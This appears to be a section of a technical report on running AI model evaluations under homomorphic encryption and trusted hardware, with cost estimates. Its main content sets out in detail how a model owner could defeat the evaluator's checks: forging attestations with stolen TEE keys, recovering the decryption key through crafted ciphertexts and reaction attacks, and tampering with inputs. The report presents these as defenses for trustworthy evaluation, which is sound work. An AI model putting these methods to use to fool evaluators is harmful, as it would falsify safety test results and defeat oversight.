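In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. To sign something, Intel's software goes through the key a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. The researchers recovered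 the key from a single signature by recording the ciphertexts as the software filled the table, then observing which ones it read back.

Intel's older enclaves for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time it was written to memory, and could detect tampering. According to Chuang and colleagues, server TEEs dropped these protections as protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. This change therefore made room for large FHE ciphertexts but also exposed the attestation keys.

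| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | A device that reads memory traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device costing under 50 euros, on DDR4 memory | Reading and writing of SGX memory, including attestation keys; also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 of equipment, on DDR5 memory | Forged reports for Intel's SGX and TDX; other signing keys from SEV-SNP |
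| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the startup firmware | Forged SEV-SNP reports |

Intel (2025) confirms that WireTap and Battering RAM can access its attestation keys. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, gives the price of the device used in that attack. *Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack that needs no such device. The attack misdirects memory writes through firmware that SEV-SNP was designed not to trust, corrupting the table that protects the virtual machine.

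Suppose the owner of the toy model buys one server and extracts its attestation key. The owner can then run the weights (1, 1) on any computer and sign an attestation that names the commitment to (2, 5). The evaluator's checks all pass, even though the score is 8 instead of 27. If the test also relied on the TEE for secrecy, the attack could expose the questions. With FHE the questions stay encrypted, but the owner could also use malformed ciphertexts to attack the decryption key.

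The hardware's vulnerability to physical attacks is unlikely to be fixed soon. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because SEV-SNP was not designed to withstand such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change its memory encryption with a software update. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that the design protects against the company running the server's software but relies on that same company to guard the hardware. In an encrypted evaluation, that company may be the model's owner, who has the strongest motive to cheat.

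### Making forgery harder

Argos avoids part of the problem because its key never enters main memory, so the method used in TEE.fail would not find it there. But Argos doesn't encrypt memory, and Drean and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. In the Battering RAM attack, a device redirects memory addresses to corrupt data or restore old values (The Hacker News, 2025). An owner with a similar device could presumably alter the weights after the enclave had hashed them, and the TPM would still sign the transcript. Argos also assumes that its TPM's timing reveals nothing, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail, a timing attack on TPMs that requires no physical access.

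Another approach is to put the machine in someone else's data center and have the evaluator verify where it is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how an attacker could evade the location checks by running the program locally and forwarding the checks to an honest machine elsewhere. In Sakurai's system, the organization that guards a server signs a certificate for its processor's unique number, and the evaluator compares that number with the one in the attestation. An attestation made with a key stolen from the owner's own server would carry the wrong number. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their processors.

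Such a certificate is only useful if the host is independent of the owner. A certificate from Google, for example, would add little to a test of Gemini. But an independent host brings back CHEX-MIX's problem. The owner's weights would be in readable form inside a TEE on someone else's premises, where physical attacks can expose them.

Joint inspection would avoid this trade-off. Both sides could examine a machine, install it in the owner's building and seal it so that neither could open it alone. The weights would never leave the site. Because FHE keeps the test questions encrypted, the seal would have to reveal tampering but not prevent eavesdropping. The evaluator could check the seal before decrypting any answers and discard them if it was broken. Detecting a broken seal afterwards would not protect unencrypted questions, since a leaked question can't be made secret again.

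Using processors from several vendors would help if the two sides distrust each other's chipmakers. Each side could supply a machine with a processor it trusts, and both machines would run the same test. Their outputs should match bit for bit if they generate the masks from the same committed random seed. The owner could compare the outputs before releasing them, which would show if the evaluator's machine had hidden weights in the ciphertexts. Using several vendors offers less protection if the owner alone holds all the machines, because memory interposer attacks have worked against both Intel and AMD processors.

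### When attestation is enough

Attested hardware is a reasonable choice when an independent host or a joint seal keeps the owner away from the machine, or when the owner would gain too little from a false score to risk being caught. It is also the more realistic option for models that need bootstrapping.

The evaluator should insist on a cryptographic proof if the owner alone controls the hardware and has a strong reason to cheat, as a state hiding a treaty violation would. A proof is also better if outsiders will have to trust the result years later. Someone who extracts an attestation key can sign false reports about past tests, so old attestations can't be trusted unless the parties recorded them publicly at the time.

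For small models, the evaluator can combine attestation with proofs. The owner attests every answer, and the evaluator then picks 30 at random for the owner to prove. This has about a 96% chance of exposing an owner who falsified a tenth of the answers, the same as with 30 hidden check items. For the small CKKS classifier discussed earlier, those 30 proofs would take at least 40 hours.

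## Decrypting the results without leaking the key or the weights

The secret key is most at risk when the evaluator decrypts the returned answers. The model owner still has every encrypted test item and could read them all with the key. A lack of integrity therefore threatens the secrecy of the test as well as the accuracy of the score. The owner's weights are also at risk, because the returned ciphertexts can reveal more about the model than its answers do.

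### A ciphertext that decrypts to the key

Viand and colleagues illustrate the danger with BV, the early scheme without maintenance operations. A BV ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, and the key holder decrypts it by computing c₀ + c₁·s. For the ciphertext (0, 1), this gives

0 + 1·s = s,

which is the secret key itself. An owner who returns (0, 1) instead of an answer, and then learns what it decrypted to, can read the whole test.

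The toy scheme with s = 7 has the same weakness. Its key holder decrypts (a, b) by computing b − a·s and dividing by 64, so the ciphertext (−64, 0) decrypts to 64·7/64 = 7, which is the key. Modern schemes have this weakness too. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) describes recovering a complete BFV key from a single decryption in Microsoft's SEAL library. On the forum of OpenFHE, another FHE library, a reply in the thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme* says one decryption is also enough for CKKS if nobody checks that the ciphertext is well formed.

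An evaluator could refuse to decrypt anything as conspicuous as (0, 1), but the owner can add an encryption of zero to make it look like any other ciphertext. The owner also already has ciphertexts like this. The relinearization key, for instance, is an encryption of s², and in BGV it is a valid ciphertext that the evaluator's software would decrypt.

### Learning the key from reactions

Evaluators don't normally show the owner what they decrypt. But the owner can also learn the key from how the evaluator reacts.

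Suppose the evaluator of the toy model knows that no allowed weights can give a score above 57, and asks for a rerun whenever a higher score appears. Suppose also that the owner knows s is between 0 and 7. The owner returns (−64, 64k) for some number k, which decrypts to s + k:

- With k = 54, the evaluator gets 61 and asks for a rerun. If s were 3 or less, the result would have been at most 57, so s is at least 4.
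- With k = 52, the evaluator gets 59 and asks again, so s is at least 6.
- With k = 51, the evaluator gets 58 and asks again, so s is 7.

Each reaction halves the number of possible keys. A real key has thousands of coefficients, but in many schemes each one is −1, 0 or 1, so the owner can work out the key a few coefficients at a time.

Like a rerun request, an error message, an early end to the test, or a decision to carry on with the next question can leak information about the key if it depends on what the evaluator decrypted. Publishing the score can leak it too. The owner can add a probe to an honest answer, so that the answer survives if a guess about the key is right and turns into nonsense if the guess is wrong. If the owner adds the same probe to every answer, the published score will be normal if the guess is right and collapse if it is wrong.

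The amount of detail in the published results limits how fast the key can leak. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most about 10 bits. Publishing which of the 1,000 questions the model got right could reveal up to 1,000 bits. Some CKKS keys have 65,536 coefficients, of which only 128 are nonzero, and specifying such a key takes about 1,460 bits. In principle, that many bits could leak through question-by-question results from two tests, or through total scores from about 150 tests. An attacker may need fewer bits, because ordinary computation can find the rest of the key once few enough coefficients are unknown.

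### What the attacker may ask for

Cryptographers define the secrecy of an encryption scheme with a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (the challenge), and has to guess which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. The definitions differ in what else the attacker may ask for. Their names start with IND (indistinguishability), followed by the kind of attack: CPA (chosen-plaintext attack) or CCA (chosen-ciphertext attack).

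| Definition | What the attacker may ask for | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Encryptions of any messages | All the main FHE schemes |
| IND-CPA-D | Also decryptions of honestly computed results, if the attacker already knows what they should be | Exact schemes with negligible decryption errors; CKKS with enough added noise |
| IND-CCA1 | Decryptions of any ciphertexts, but only before receiving the challenge | None of the main schemes on their own |
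| IND-SA | Decryptions of any ciphertexts at any time, but the attacker has to state how each was computed from the client's own ciphertexts, and both challenge messages must give the same result | An exact scheme with a proof of the computation, if the client keeps its ciphertexts |
| vCCA | Decryptions of any ciphertexts at any time, except results that would give away the challenge | FHE with proofs about both the inputs and the computation |
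| IND-CCA2 | Decryptions of anything except the challenge itself | No FHE scheme |

No FHE scheme can meet IND-CCA2 because the attacker can add 1 to the encrypted challenge, ask for the decryption of the result, and subtract 1. IND-CCA1 is possible in principle, but *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE* describes BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE as "trivially CCA1 insecure". An attacker can break them by asking for the decryption of a ciphertext like (0, 1).

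A separate family of definitions covers reaction attacks, in which the attacker learns only whether a ciphertext is valid. Walter shows that, in general, neither IND-SA nor security against reaction attacks implies the other. Only an IND-SA attacker has to account for every ciphertext it submits.

### Noise in honest CKKS answers

IND-CPA-D exists because CKKS can leak its key even when everybody follows the rules. The key holder doesn't round away the noise after decrypting, so the result still contains it. In the first toy example, the honest ciphertext (450, 774) decrypted to 1720, or 26.875 after dividing by 64. An evaluator using CKKS might publish 26.875 instead of rounding it to 27. The owner could then multiply by 64 to get 1720 and work out that

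450·s = 774 − 1720 = −946 (mod 4096).

Only s = 7 and s = 2055 satisfy this equation. The noise was meant to prevent this calculation, but publishing the digits removed that protection. Li and Micciancio demonstrated the weakness in 2021, as Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues recount. Exact schemes avoid it as long as decryption errors are extremely rare. Brzuska and colleagues point to recent attacks that break the IND-CPA-D security of exact schemes when errors happen, or when an attacker can cause them, with non-negligible probability.

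The standard defense is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise to each decrypted value before releasing it. The added noise has to be much larger than the noise already there. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, give a computer-checked proof that flooding increases an attacker's chance of winning the game by at most

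√(qn) / (2γ),

where q is the number of released answers, n is the number of values in each, and γ is how many times wider the new noise is than the limit on the old. For 1,000 answers with 65,536 values each, keeping this below one in a million takes a γ of about 4 billion, which costs 32 bits of precision. Adding up the risk of each answer separately would give q√n / (2γ) and cost another 5 bits. The proof assumes that the old noise never exceeds its limit, and Lee and colleagues haven't verified a particular CKKS deployment.

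An evaluator can mostly avoid this loss by releasing only whether each answer is right, instead of the model's numerical outputs. The noise can change that result only when two options have nearly equal scores.

Flooding doesn't help against the reaction attack above. IND-CPA-D allows only honestly computed ciphertexts, and a dishonest owner can return anything.

### A correct computation on tampered inputs

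Viand and colleagues claimed that their 2023 construction makes FHE IND-CCA1 secure, because the client would decrypt only the results of correct computations with allowed server inputs.

Manulis and Nguyen (2024), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, showed that the claim was wrong. As Walter explains, an attacker can tamper with the input ciphertexts and then compute on them correctly. Take an owner who has committed to the weights (2, 5) and uses them. Instead of the evaluator's item, the owner runs the model on the ciphertexts (−64, 0) and (0, 0):

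2·(−64, 0) + 5·(0, 0) + (0, 64) = (−128, 64).

This decrypts to (64 + 128·7)/64 = 15, which is 2s + 1, so the answer reveals the key. All three clauses of the proof still hold: the weights match the commitment, they lie in the allowed range, and the owner computed the result correctly.

The repair makes the owner prove where the inputs came from. The slides for the conference talk, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), set it out in two steps:

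1. The client protects every fresh ciphertext against tampering. With secret-key encryption, it can attach an authentication code or a signature. With public-key encryption, it can encrypt each message twice under different keys and prove that the two ciphertexts match.
2. The server uses a SNARK to prove that it computed the result correctly and that it knows valid protected ciphertexts from which the result follows.

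The bootstrapping key contains an encryption of the secret key, so the client leaves that encryption unprotected. The server can still use it for bootstrapping but can't pass it off as an input. The repaired scheme meets vCCA, which is strictly stronger than IND-CCA1. Manulis and Nguyen also built the first IND-CCA1 scheme based on bootstrapping, which many cryptographers had thought impossible.

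This protection requires more work from the server. Walter notes that the SNARK has to cover the checks on the input ciphertexts, which probably adds a lot of overhead, and must have properties that most practical SNARKs lack. Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026) have since built a scheme stronger than IND-CCA1 whose security depends only on the assumption that bootstrapped FHE already needs. The scheme is one-hop, so a server can compute on fresh ciphertexts but not on the results of an earlier computation.

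An evaluator can protect the inputs more easily by checking every proof against its own stored ciphertexts, as Walter proposes. If the evaluator encrypts with a secret key, this check achieves IND-SA, which he introduced for this purpose. In the example above, the evaluator would see that the proof refers to (−64, 0) instead of (100, 893) and refuse to decrypt.

Walter's proof assumes that the client knows the function, but in an encrypted test part of the function is the owner's secret weights. The commitment fixes those weights, and the range clause has to ensure that they can't cause a decryption error. Walter's analysis also covers only exact schemes. For CKKS, which is approximate, Brzuska and colleagues define a stronger version of vCCA called vCCA-D. They show that some of Manulis and Nguyen's constructions, including the one with authentication codes, meet it if the underlying scheme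 meets IND-CPA-D. The double-encryption method with publicly checkable proofs fails once decryption can contain errors.

### The October 2026 attack on CKKS

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of what reactions can reveal. Earlier reaction attacks recovered keys from exact schemes such as BGV, BFV and TFHE, often by sending many small variations of one ciphertext, which a client might notice. The new attack works on CKKS and randomizes every ciphertext it sends.

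It requires three conditions:

- The client decrypts ciphertexts that the server supplies.
- The client checks whether the decrypted values lie in an expected range.
- The server can observe something that depends on the outcome, such as a retry or an error.

The server also needs the public encryption key and enough rotation keys to move a polynomial's coefficients into separate slots. CKKS bootstrapping needs the same rotation keys, so an evaluator can't withhold them from an owner whose model requires bootstrapping. The owner also needs the public key, or a supply of encrypted zeros, to mask the results.

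Anyone can use the public key to make a ciphertext that encrypts the secret key, and the attack starts from this ciphertext. The server moves the key's coefficients into slots, picks out one slot and enlarges its value. The result passes the client's range check if that coefficient is 0 and fails if it is 1 or −1. Once the server has found the nonzero coefficients, it needs one more query for each to learn its sign. For a key with N coefficients, the attack takes at most 2N queries, and about 1.67N on average for a typical key.

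When few coefficients are nonzero, the server can test many slots at once and search only the groups that fail. It can then find the signs by solving a small lattice problem, without further queries.

| Secret key | Queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 coefficients, about two-thirds nonzero | 6,832 | 30 seconds |
| 65,536 coefficients, about two-thirds nonzero | 109,232 | 142 minutes |
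| 65,536 coefficients, 128 nonzero | 1,801 | About 25 minutes for the signs |

Bian and colleagues recovered the full key in every trial. They timed the attack on a simulated client that reacts immediately, so a real attack would take as long as the evaluator took to react. An evaluator who reacted to each answer separately would reveal a sparse key within a test of about 2,000 questions.

Adding more noise is not a practical defense, because the enlarged value is four times the permitted maximum and noise large enough to hide it would make the client reject honest answers too. Bian and colleagues recommend giving the same visible response whatever the check finds. Where that isn't possible, the client should limit how often it reacts under each key and watch for unusually many rejections. Verifiable FHE would stop the attack because the server couldn't prove that the agreed circuit had produced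 its ciphertexts, but Bian and colleagues consider it too slow for most deployments. An evaluator can follow the first recommendation more easily than a commercial service can, because a test can run to the end without any response.

### What the evaluator learns about the weights

The owner worries that the returned ciphertexts could leak the weights. The evaluator knows the secret key and the errors in the original ciphertexts, and can use both to analyze the returned ones.

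Earlier, the owner of the toy model added encryptions of zero to hide the 450 in (450, 774), which would have revealed 100w₁ + 50w₂. That isn't enough if the noise stays visible. The evaluator chose the errors 1 and −2 and finds a noise of −8 in the result, so

w₁ − 2w₂ = −8.

The score of 27 gives another equation, 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 26, and only (2, 5) satisfies both equations. A fresh encryption of zero adds a little noise, but in this example an extra 1 or 2 would still leave only a few candidates.

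FHE researchers call the missing property circuit privacy. It requires the returned ciphertext to look like a fresh encryption of the same answer, whatever the server computed. Viand and colleagues use a slightly weaker requirement for a server's private inputs. If two sets of weights give the same answer, the evaluator must not be able to tell which set the owner used, even with the secret key.

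The owner can do this by bootstrapping the result in a special way or by noise flooding, this time applied to the ciphertext. Suppose the noise in an answer is always between −28 and 28, and the owner adds a random whole number between −B and B. Two models that give the same answer then produce noise distributions that differ by at most 56/(2B + 1). To bring this below one in a million, B has to be about 28 million. The toy scheme can absorb a total error of only about 32, so it has no room for flooding. A real scheme needs a larger modulus to make room, which slows every ciphertext operation. The bound also grows with each answer, reaching one in a thousand after 1,000 answers.

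Flooding protects only the ciphertext. The owner also sends a proof, which must be zero-knowledge because it could otherwise leak the weights.

The owner already has to prove that the masks encrypt zero, since otherwise the owner could add one of the probes that reveal the key. The proof must also show that the flooding noise stays within the agreed limit, because too much noise can change the decrypted result even when the mask encrypts zero. For example, adding −25 to the noise of −8 gives −33, and the evaluator decrypts 26 instead of 27. The proof doesn't have to show that the owner chose the noise at random, because poorly chosen noise exposes only the owner's weights.

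Viand and colleagues assume that the client generates its keys and encrypts its inputs honestly. An evaluator who breaks this assumption can learn more about the weights. For example, if the entries of an item are supposed to lie between 0 and 4, an evaluator can encrypt (1, 8) and get the score w₁ + 8w₂ + 1 = 43. Since both weights are below 8, this score reveals that w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5. The owner could demand a proof that each item is in range, but Viand and colleagues expect such proofs to take too much computation for most uses.

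### What the answers themselves reveal

No encryption can hide what follows from the answers. In the toy model, two honest scores are enough to work out the weights.

For a language model, the risk of leaking the weights depends on how much of the output the evaluator receives. A letter from A to D carries at most 2 bits, so 5,000 multiple-choice answers carry at most 10,000 bits, while a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights contains 32 billion bits. The evaluator would learn how the model behaves on the test but almost nothing about the individual weights.

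Full logits reveal much more. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the same 4,096 hidden values. Every list of 128,000 logits then lies in a 4,096-dimensional space. After collecting about 4,096 sufficiently different lists, the evaluator can work out that space, which reveals the model's internal width and, up to an unknown change of coordinates, its final layer. One long prompt could supply that many lists if the owner returned logits at every position.

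An owner can limit this by returning logits only for the permitted answers, such as the four letters, and only at the last position. This makes hidden check items less useful, because full logits are much better at exposing a substituted model. Before the test, the owner and the evaluator have to agree on which logits will be returned and how many answers in total the evaluator may decrypt.

### A procedure for decrypting

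An evaluator can reduce all these risks by deciding everything in advance and telling the owner very little afterwards:

1. **Fix the test.** Before sending anything, the evaluator commits to the items, the scoring rule, the form of the published result and the date of publication. The rule has to cover garbled answers too. On a test for dangerous abilities, it shouldn't count them as evidence that the model is safe, or the owner would profit from garbling them.
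2. **Make new keys.** The evaluator generates keys for this test alone, encrypts the items and stores a copy of every ciphertext.
3. **Wait for everything.** The owner returns all the answers and proofs before the evaluator decrypts any of them. The owner then can't use one reaction to design the next ciphertext.
4. **Verify first.** On a machine that doesn't hold the secret key, the evaluator checks that every proof is valid and refers to the stored ciphertexts, the agreed architecture and the owner's commitment.
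5. **Abort without detail.** If any check fails, the evaluator decrypts nothing and announces only that the test is void.
6. **Decrypt and score in private.** The evaluator applies the scoring rule, however odd the answers look, and doesn't ask for reruns or explanations.
7. **Release only aggregates.** The evaluator publishes a pass or fail, or a rounded score, on the agreed date.
8. **Change the keys.** The evaluator never decrypts another ciphertext from the owner under the old keys.

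Steps 4 and 5 offer less protection when the evaluator has to decrypt a proof before checking it, because the owner can learn something about the key even from a void test. In that case, the evaluator should allow very few attempts.

Even when every proof is valid, publishing only aggregate results limits what the model's owner can learn about the test questions. An owner could commit to a model that answers well on virology and badly on everything else, and a list of marks for each question would then show which ones were about virology. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit. A score rounded to the nearest 5% has 21 possible values, so it reveals at most 4.4 bits.

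New keys protect only new ciphertexts. The owner can keep the old ciphertexts indefinitely, and anyone who later obtains the old key can read them. If the evaluator reuses the same items in another test, the owner holds them under two keys, and a leak of either key would expose them. An evaluator who suspects that a key has leaked has to replace the test items as well as the key.

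## What a verified encrypted evaluation costs

Before adding any check, an owner and an evaluator must be able to run the encrypted inference itself in a practical amount of time, and it has become much faster. Lim and colleagues name THOR, Tricycle and Powerformer as examples of systems that run a whole language model under encryption. In 2025, THOR took 602 seconds on one A100 graphics processor (GPU) to run 128 tokens through BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's program on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

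Encrypted inference on larger models has become faster too. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted THOR's method to Llama-3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The adapted method took 1,652 seconds on one H100 for a 128-token input. Their own system, Themis, took 366 seconds, and TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds.

The fastest system is Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. Belfort, a company that grew out of KU Leuven, released it on November 30, 2026. According to De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, it starts answering within five seconds on eight B200 GPUs. After that, it generates 1.7 tokens per second, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*.

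| System and model | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, BERT-base | One A100 | 602 s for 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues |
| MOAI, BERT-base | One H200 | 141 s for 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, BERT-base | Eight H100s | 4.9 s for 128 tokens | You and colleagues |
| Themis, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s for 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues |
| TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s for 128 tokens | You and colleagues |
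| TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s for 128 tokens | You and colleagues |
| Bel-0, Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | Under 5 s to the first token, then 1.7 tokens per second | De Poorter; Belfort |

Comparisons in this field need some care. *Cachemir* (2026), for example, calculates its competitors' times from operation counts instead of running their software.

There is less evidence on accuracy. In Themis, replacing the model's functions with polynomials raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79 on 1,016 tokens. Fan et al. do not report perplexity for the encrypted run, but three encrypted runs on one input all gave the expected next token. You et al. report an error of 0.035% in the model's final hidden values. Errors this small should rarely change a multiple-choice answer, but none of these results is a benchmark score.

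Small networks can run on encrypted data using an ordinary processor. Google's HEIR compiler turns trained models into programs that do this, and Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) gives single-thread times for four such programs. A credit card fraud detector takes 2 seconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds without encryption, and loses about 2 bits of precision. A set of neural networks that detect unusual network traffic takes 30 seconds, a recommendation model 5 minutes, and a 10-layer network that detects a spoken keyword 20 minutes. The last three need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory.

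### A budget for 1,000 questions

The computing time for a test is roughly

total = setup + commitment + N × (encrypted inference + proof + checking),

where N is the number of encrypted runs. N can be smaller than the number of questions if each question has its own slot in the ciphertexts.

HEIR's fraud detector is a small network with 82 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 values, and an output for each possible answer. Its hidden layers are the same size as those of the classifier of Cascudo and colleagues, which apparently squares its hidden values. If a network of this shape also squares its hidden values, and each one has its own ciphertext, the 2025 prover's range proofs should again take 80 minutes.

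Each ciphertext has 8,192 slots, so all 1,000 questions fit in a single run, which would take 80 minutes to prove. Proving a separate run for each question would take 56 days. The rescalings after the weighted sums would add to the 80 minutes, while the faster 2026 version of the prover should reduce the total.

The language model estimate is for 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 128 tokens each, with one-token answers. At TurboFHE's speed, the encrypted inference takes 26 hours on one H100, which costs about $80 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

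Nobody has yet published an end-to-end proof of an encrypted language-model inference. Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0's server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption. Any estimate of a proof's cost is therefore an extrapolation, and the most optimistic one uses Laminate's overhead of 21 to 33 times. If that overhead also applied to encrypted language-model inference, the whole test would take 550 to 870 GPU-hours and cost $1,650 to $2,600. It would take three to four and a half days on eight GPUs.

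This estimate could be far off. Laminate doesn't hide the owner's weights or support CKKS, the scheme TurboFHE uses. A 128-token question also needs about 128 times as many gates as Laminate's largest test circuits had. The 2025 range proofs for single multiplications took 3,000 times as long as the multiplications themselves. If a proof about the CKKS ciphertexts took 3,000 times as long as the inference, it would take about nine years on one GPU. That figure doesn't account for the difficulty of proving bootstrapping.

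| For 1,000 questions | Small network, one run | Llama-3-8B, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Seconds (extrapolated from HEIR) | 6 minutes to upload the keys at 1 gigabit per second (calculated) |
| Commitment | Seconds (extrapolated) | About a minute (extrapolated from FlashProve) |
| Encrypted inference | Under a minute (extrapolated) | 26 GPU-hours (extrapolated from one measured run) |
| Proof | At least 80 minutes on 48 threads with the 2025 prover (extrapolated) | 530 to 840 GPU-hours (extrapolated from Laminate) |
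| Checking | Seconds (extrapolated) | Unknown |
| Memory | Unknown for the prover | 59 GiB of GPU memory for inference (measured for Themis); unknown for the prover |
| Traffic | 129 MB of encrypted inputs (calculated) | 45 GB of keys (measured for Bel-0), 0.5 GB of questions and answers (extrapolated), at least 52 GB of proofs (extrapolated) |

The 45 gigabytes are evaluation keys, which the server needs for operations such as relinearization and bootstrapping. An evaluator who makes new keys for every test has to upload a new set each time. Bel-0's public preview avoids this by giving all users the same secret key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. An evaluator couldn't use the preview for secret questions, but Belfort says testers have already run the system with their own keys.

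### What lowers the cost

Keeping answers short saves the most time. Bel-0 takes up to 5 seconds for a one-token answer and about a minute for a 100-token answer, so 1,000 questions would take up to 83 minutes or about 17 hours, respectively. If questions require long reasoning, 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 68 days at 1.7 tokens per second, and Bel-0 can't handle more than 513 tokens per request, including the prompt.

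Long answers also cause a problem with decryption. In most systems, the client decrypts the scores, picks the next token, encrypts it and sends it back. An evaluator who does this has to decrypt results before the test is over, which breaks the procedure for protecting the key. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a system called AR-HE that avoids this by picking each token under encryption. The client sends one prompt and can stay offline until the end. With GPT-2 small, AR-HE took 4,630 seconds on one H100 to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each later token. Picking tokens on the client's side would have reduced the server's time by only 2.2%, so nearly all of that time goes to running the model.

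Batching helps language models too, though less than it helps small networks. Eight H100s working together answer one question in 25.3 seconds, so 1,000 questions take 7 hours. If each GPU works on its own questions, they finish in 3.3 hours because they don't have to wait for one another. Splitting a question across GPUs makes sense when a chatbot user is waiting for a reply, but not for an evaluation.

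The evaluator can also leave part of the prompt unencrypted. For example, a test could encrypt only the question and leave the instructions and worked examples readable. An earlier system that Fan and colleagues cite took 85 seconds on eight consumer GPUs to run Llama-2-7B on 4,096 tokens, with only the last 128 encrypted.

Smaller circuits speed up both the inference and the proof. Fan and colleagues started with polynomials accurate to 12 bits, then allowed larger errors wherever the model tolerated them. This cut the combined degree of the polynomials for the SiLU function across 32 layers from 2,048 to 736, while perplexity stayed at 12.79. AR-HE reduced bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072, mainly by keeping encrypted results from earlier tokens.

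Lasagne, the system by Zhang and colleagues, looks promising for proofs on small networks. The example network has about 19,000 weights and needs roughly two gates for each, so a circuit of 2²⁰ gates could handle about 27 questions. At 6 to 12 minutes per circuit, 1,000 questions would take 4 to 8 hours on one core, or about 3 hours if the work can be spread over 16 slots. The network would have to run on integers, and the owner would still need a way to hide the weights. Lasagne doesn't help with large models yet, because even at its best measured speed, one 128-token question for an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 16 years on one core.

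A good GPU prover can make proving much faster for unencrypted inference, but no prover for encrypted evaluation has achieved a comparable speedup. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint in which proving unencrypted inference with Llama-3 8B took 150 seconds per token on one core. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for a larger model on an H100.

Faster FHE hardware is also coming. Google's colleagues ran HEIR's recommendation model on a GPU in about half a second, compared with 5 minutes on one processor thread. Belfort already had an accelerator on Amazon's cloud marketplace in 2025, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). It now plans dedicated hardware that would, by 2029, make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Such hardware would also speed up proofs computed under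 encryption, because they use the same ciphertext operations as the inference. It would speed up proofs about ciphertexts much less, because those use different arithmetic.

Faster bootstrapping may help only modestly, because it takes a small share of the time needed to run an encrypted language model. In a typical Themis layer that share is about a fifth, so making bootstrapping five times faster would save about 17%. *MOAI* (2026) reports that for Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping takes about a seventh of the GPU time in each layer, while multiplying by the weights takes about three quarters. Jain, Lin and colleagues made TFHE-style bootstrapping 4.5 to 7.5 times faster in *New Techniques for Fast and Shallow FHE Bootstrapping and Beyond* (2026), but encrypted language models mostly use a different scheme, CKKS.

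### Auditing a random sample

The owner doesn't have to prove every answer. An audit of a random sample could work as follows:

1. The owner runs the whole test, hashes every input, intermediate result and output into a Merkle tree, and sends the evaluator the root along with the encrypted answers.
2. The evaluator picks a few questions at random and names them only after receiving the root.
3. The owner proves those runs, or someone reruns them and compares the ciphertexts bit for bit.
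4. The evaluator decrypts the answers only if every sampled run passes.

Storing all the intermediate ciphertexts for Llama-3-8B would take up to 16 gigabytes per question, or 16 terabytes for the test, because the values passed from each layer to the next fill about 16 ciphertexts of up to 31 megabytes each. The owner can store only the hashes instead, since running the program again produces the same ciphertexts, provided that the masks come from a committed random seed.

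The evaluator can choose the sample size by deciding how large a change in the score would matter. To raise or lower a score by 10 percentage points, the owner must falsify at least a tenth of the answers, and 30 samples give the evaluator at least a 95% chance of catching this, as with hidden check items. A change of 5 points requires 59 samples for the same chance. Proving 30 runs would take 16 to 25 GPU-hours at Laminate's ratio, compared with 530 to 840 for proving every run. Rerunning the 30 would take 47 GPU-minutes, or 3% of the GPU time for the full encrypted inference.

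Checking single layers instead of whole runs doesn't reduce the work. An owner could falsify just one of the 32 layers, so checking a random layer from a falsified run would expose the cheating only 1 time in 32. If a tenth of the runs were falsified, the evaluator would need to check about 960 layers for a 95% chance of catching a falsified layer, which is as much computation as 30 whole runs. Checking single layers might still be useful if a proof of a whole run didn't fit in memory.

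Random auditing protects the score much better than it protects the key. An owner who hides one malicious ciphertext among 1,000 answers has a 97% chance of escaping a 30-question audit, so the evaluator still has to avoid reacting to the decrypted answers.

### The MIRI design

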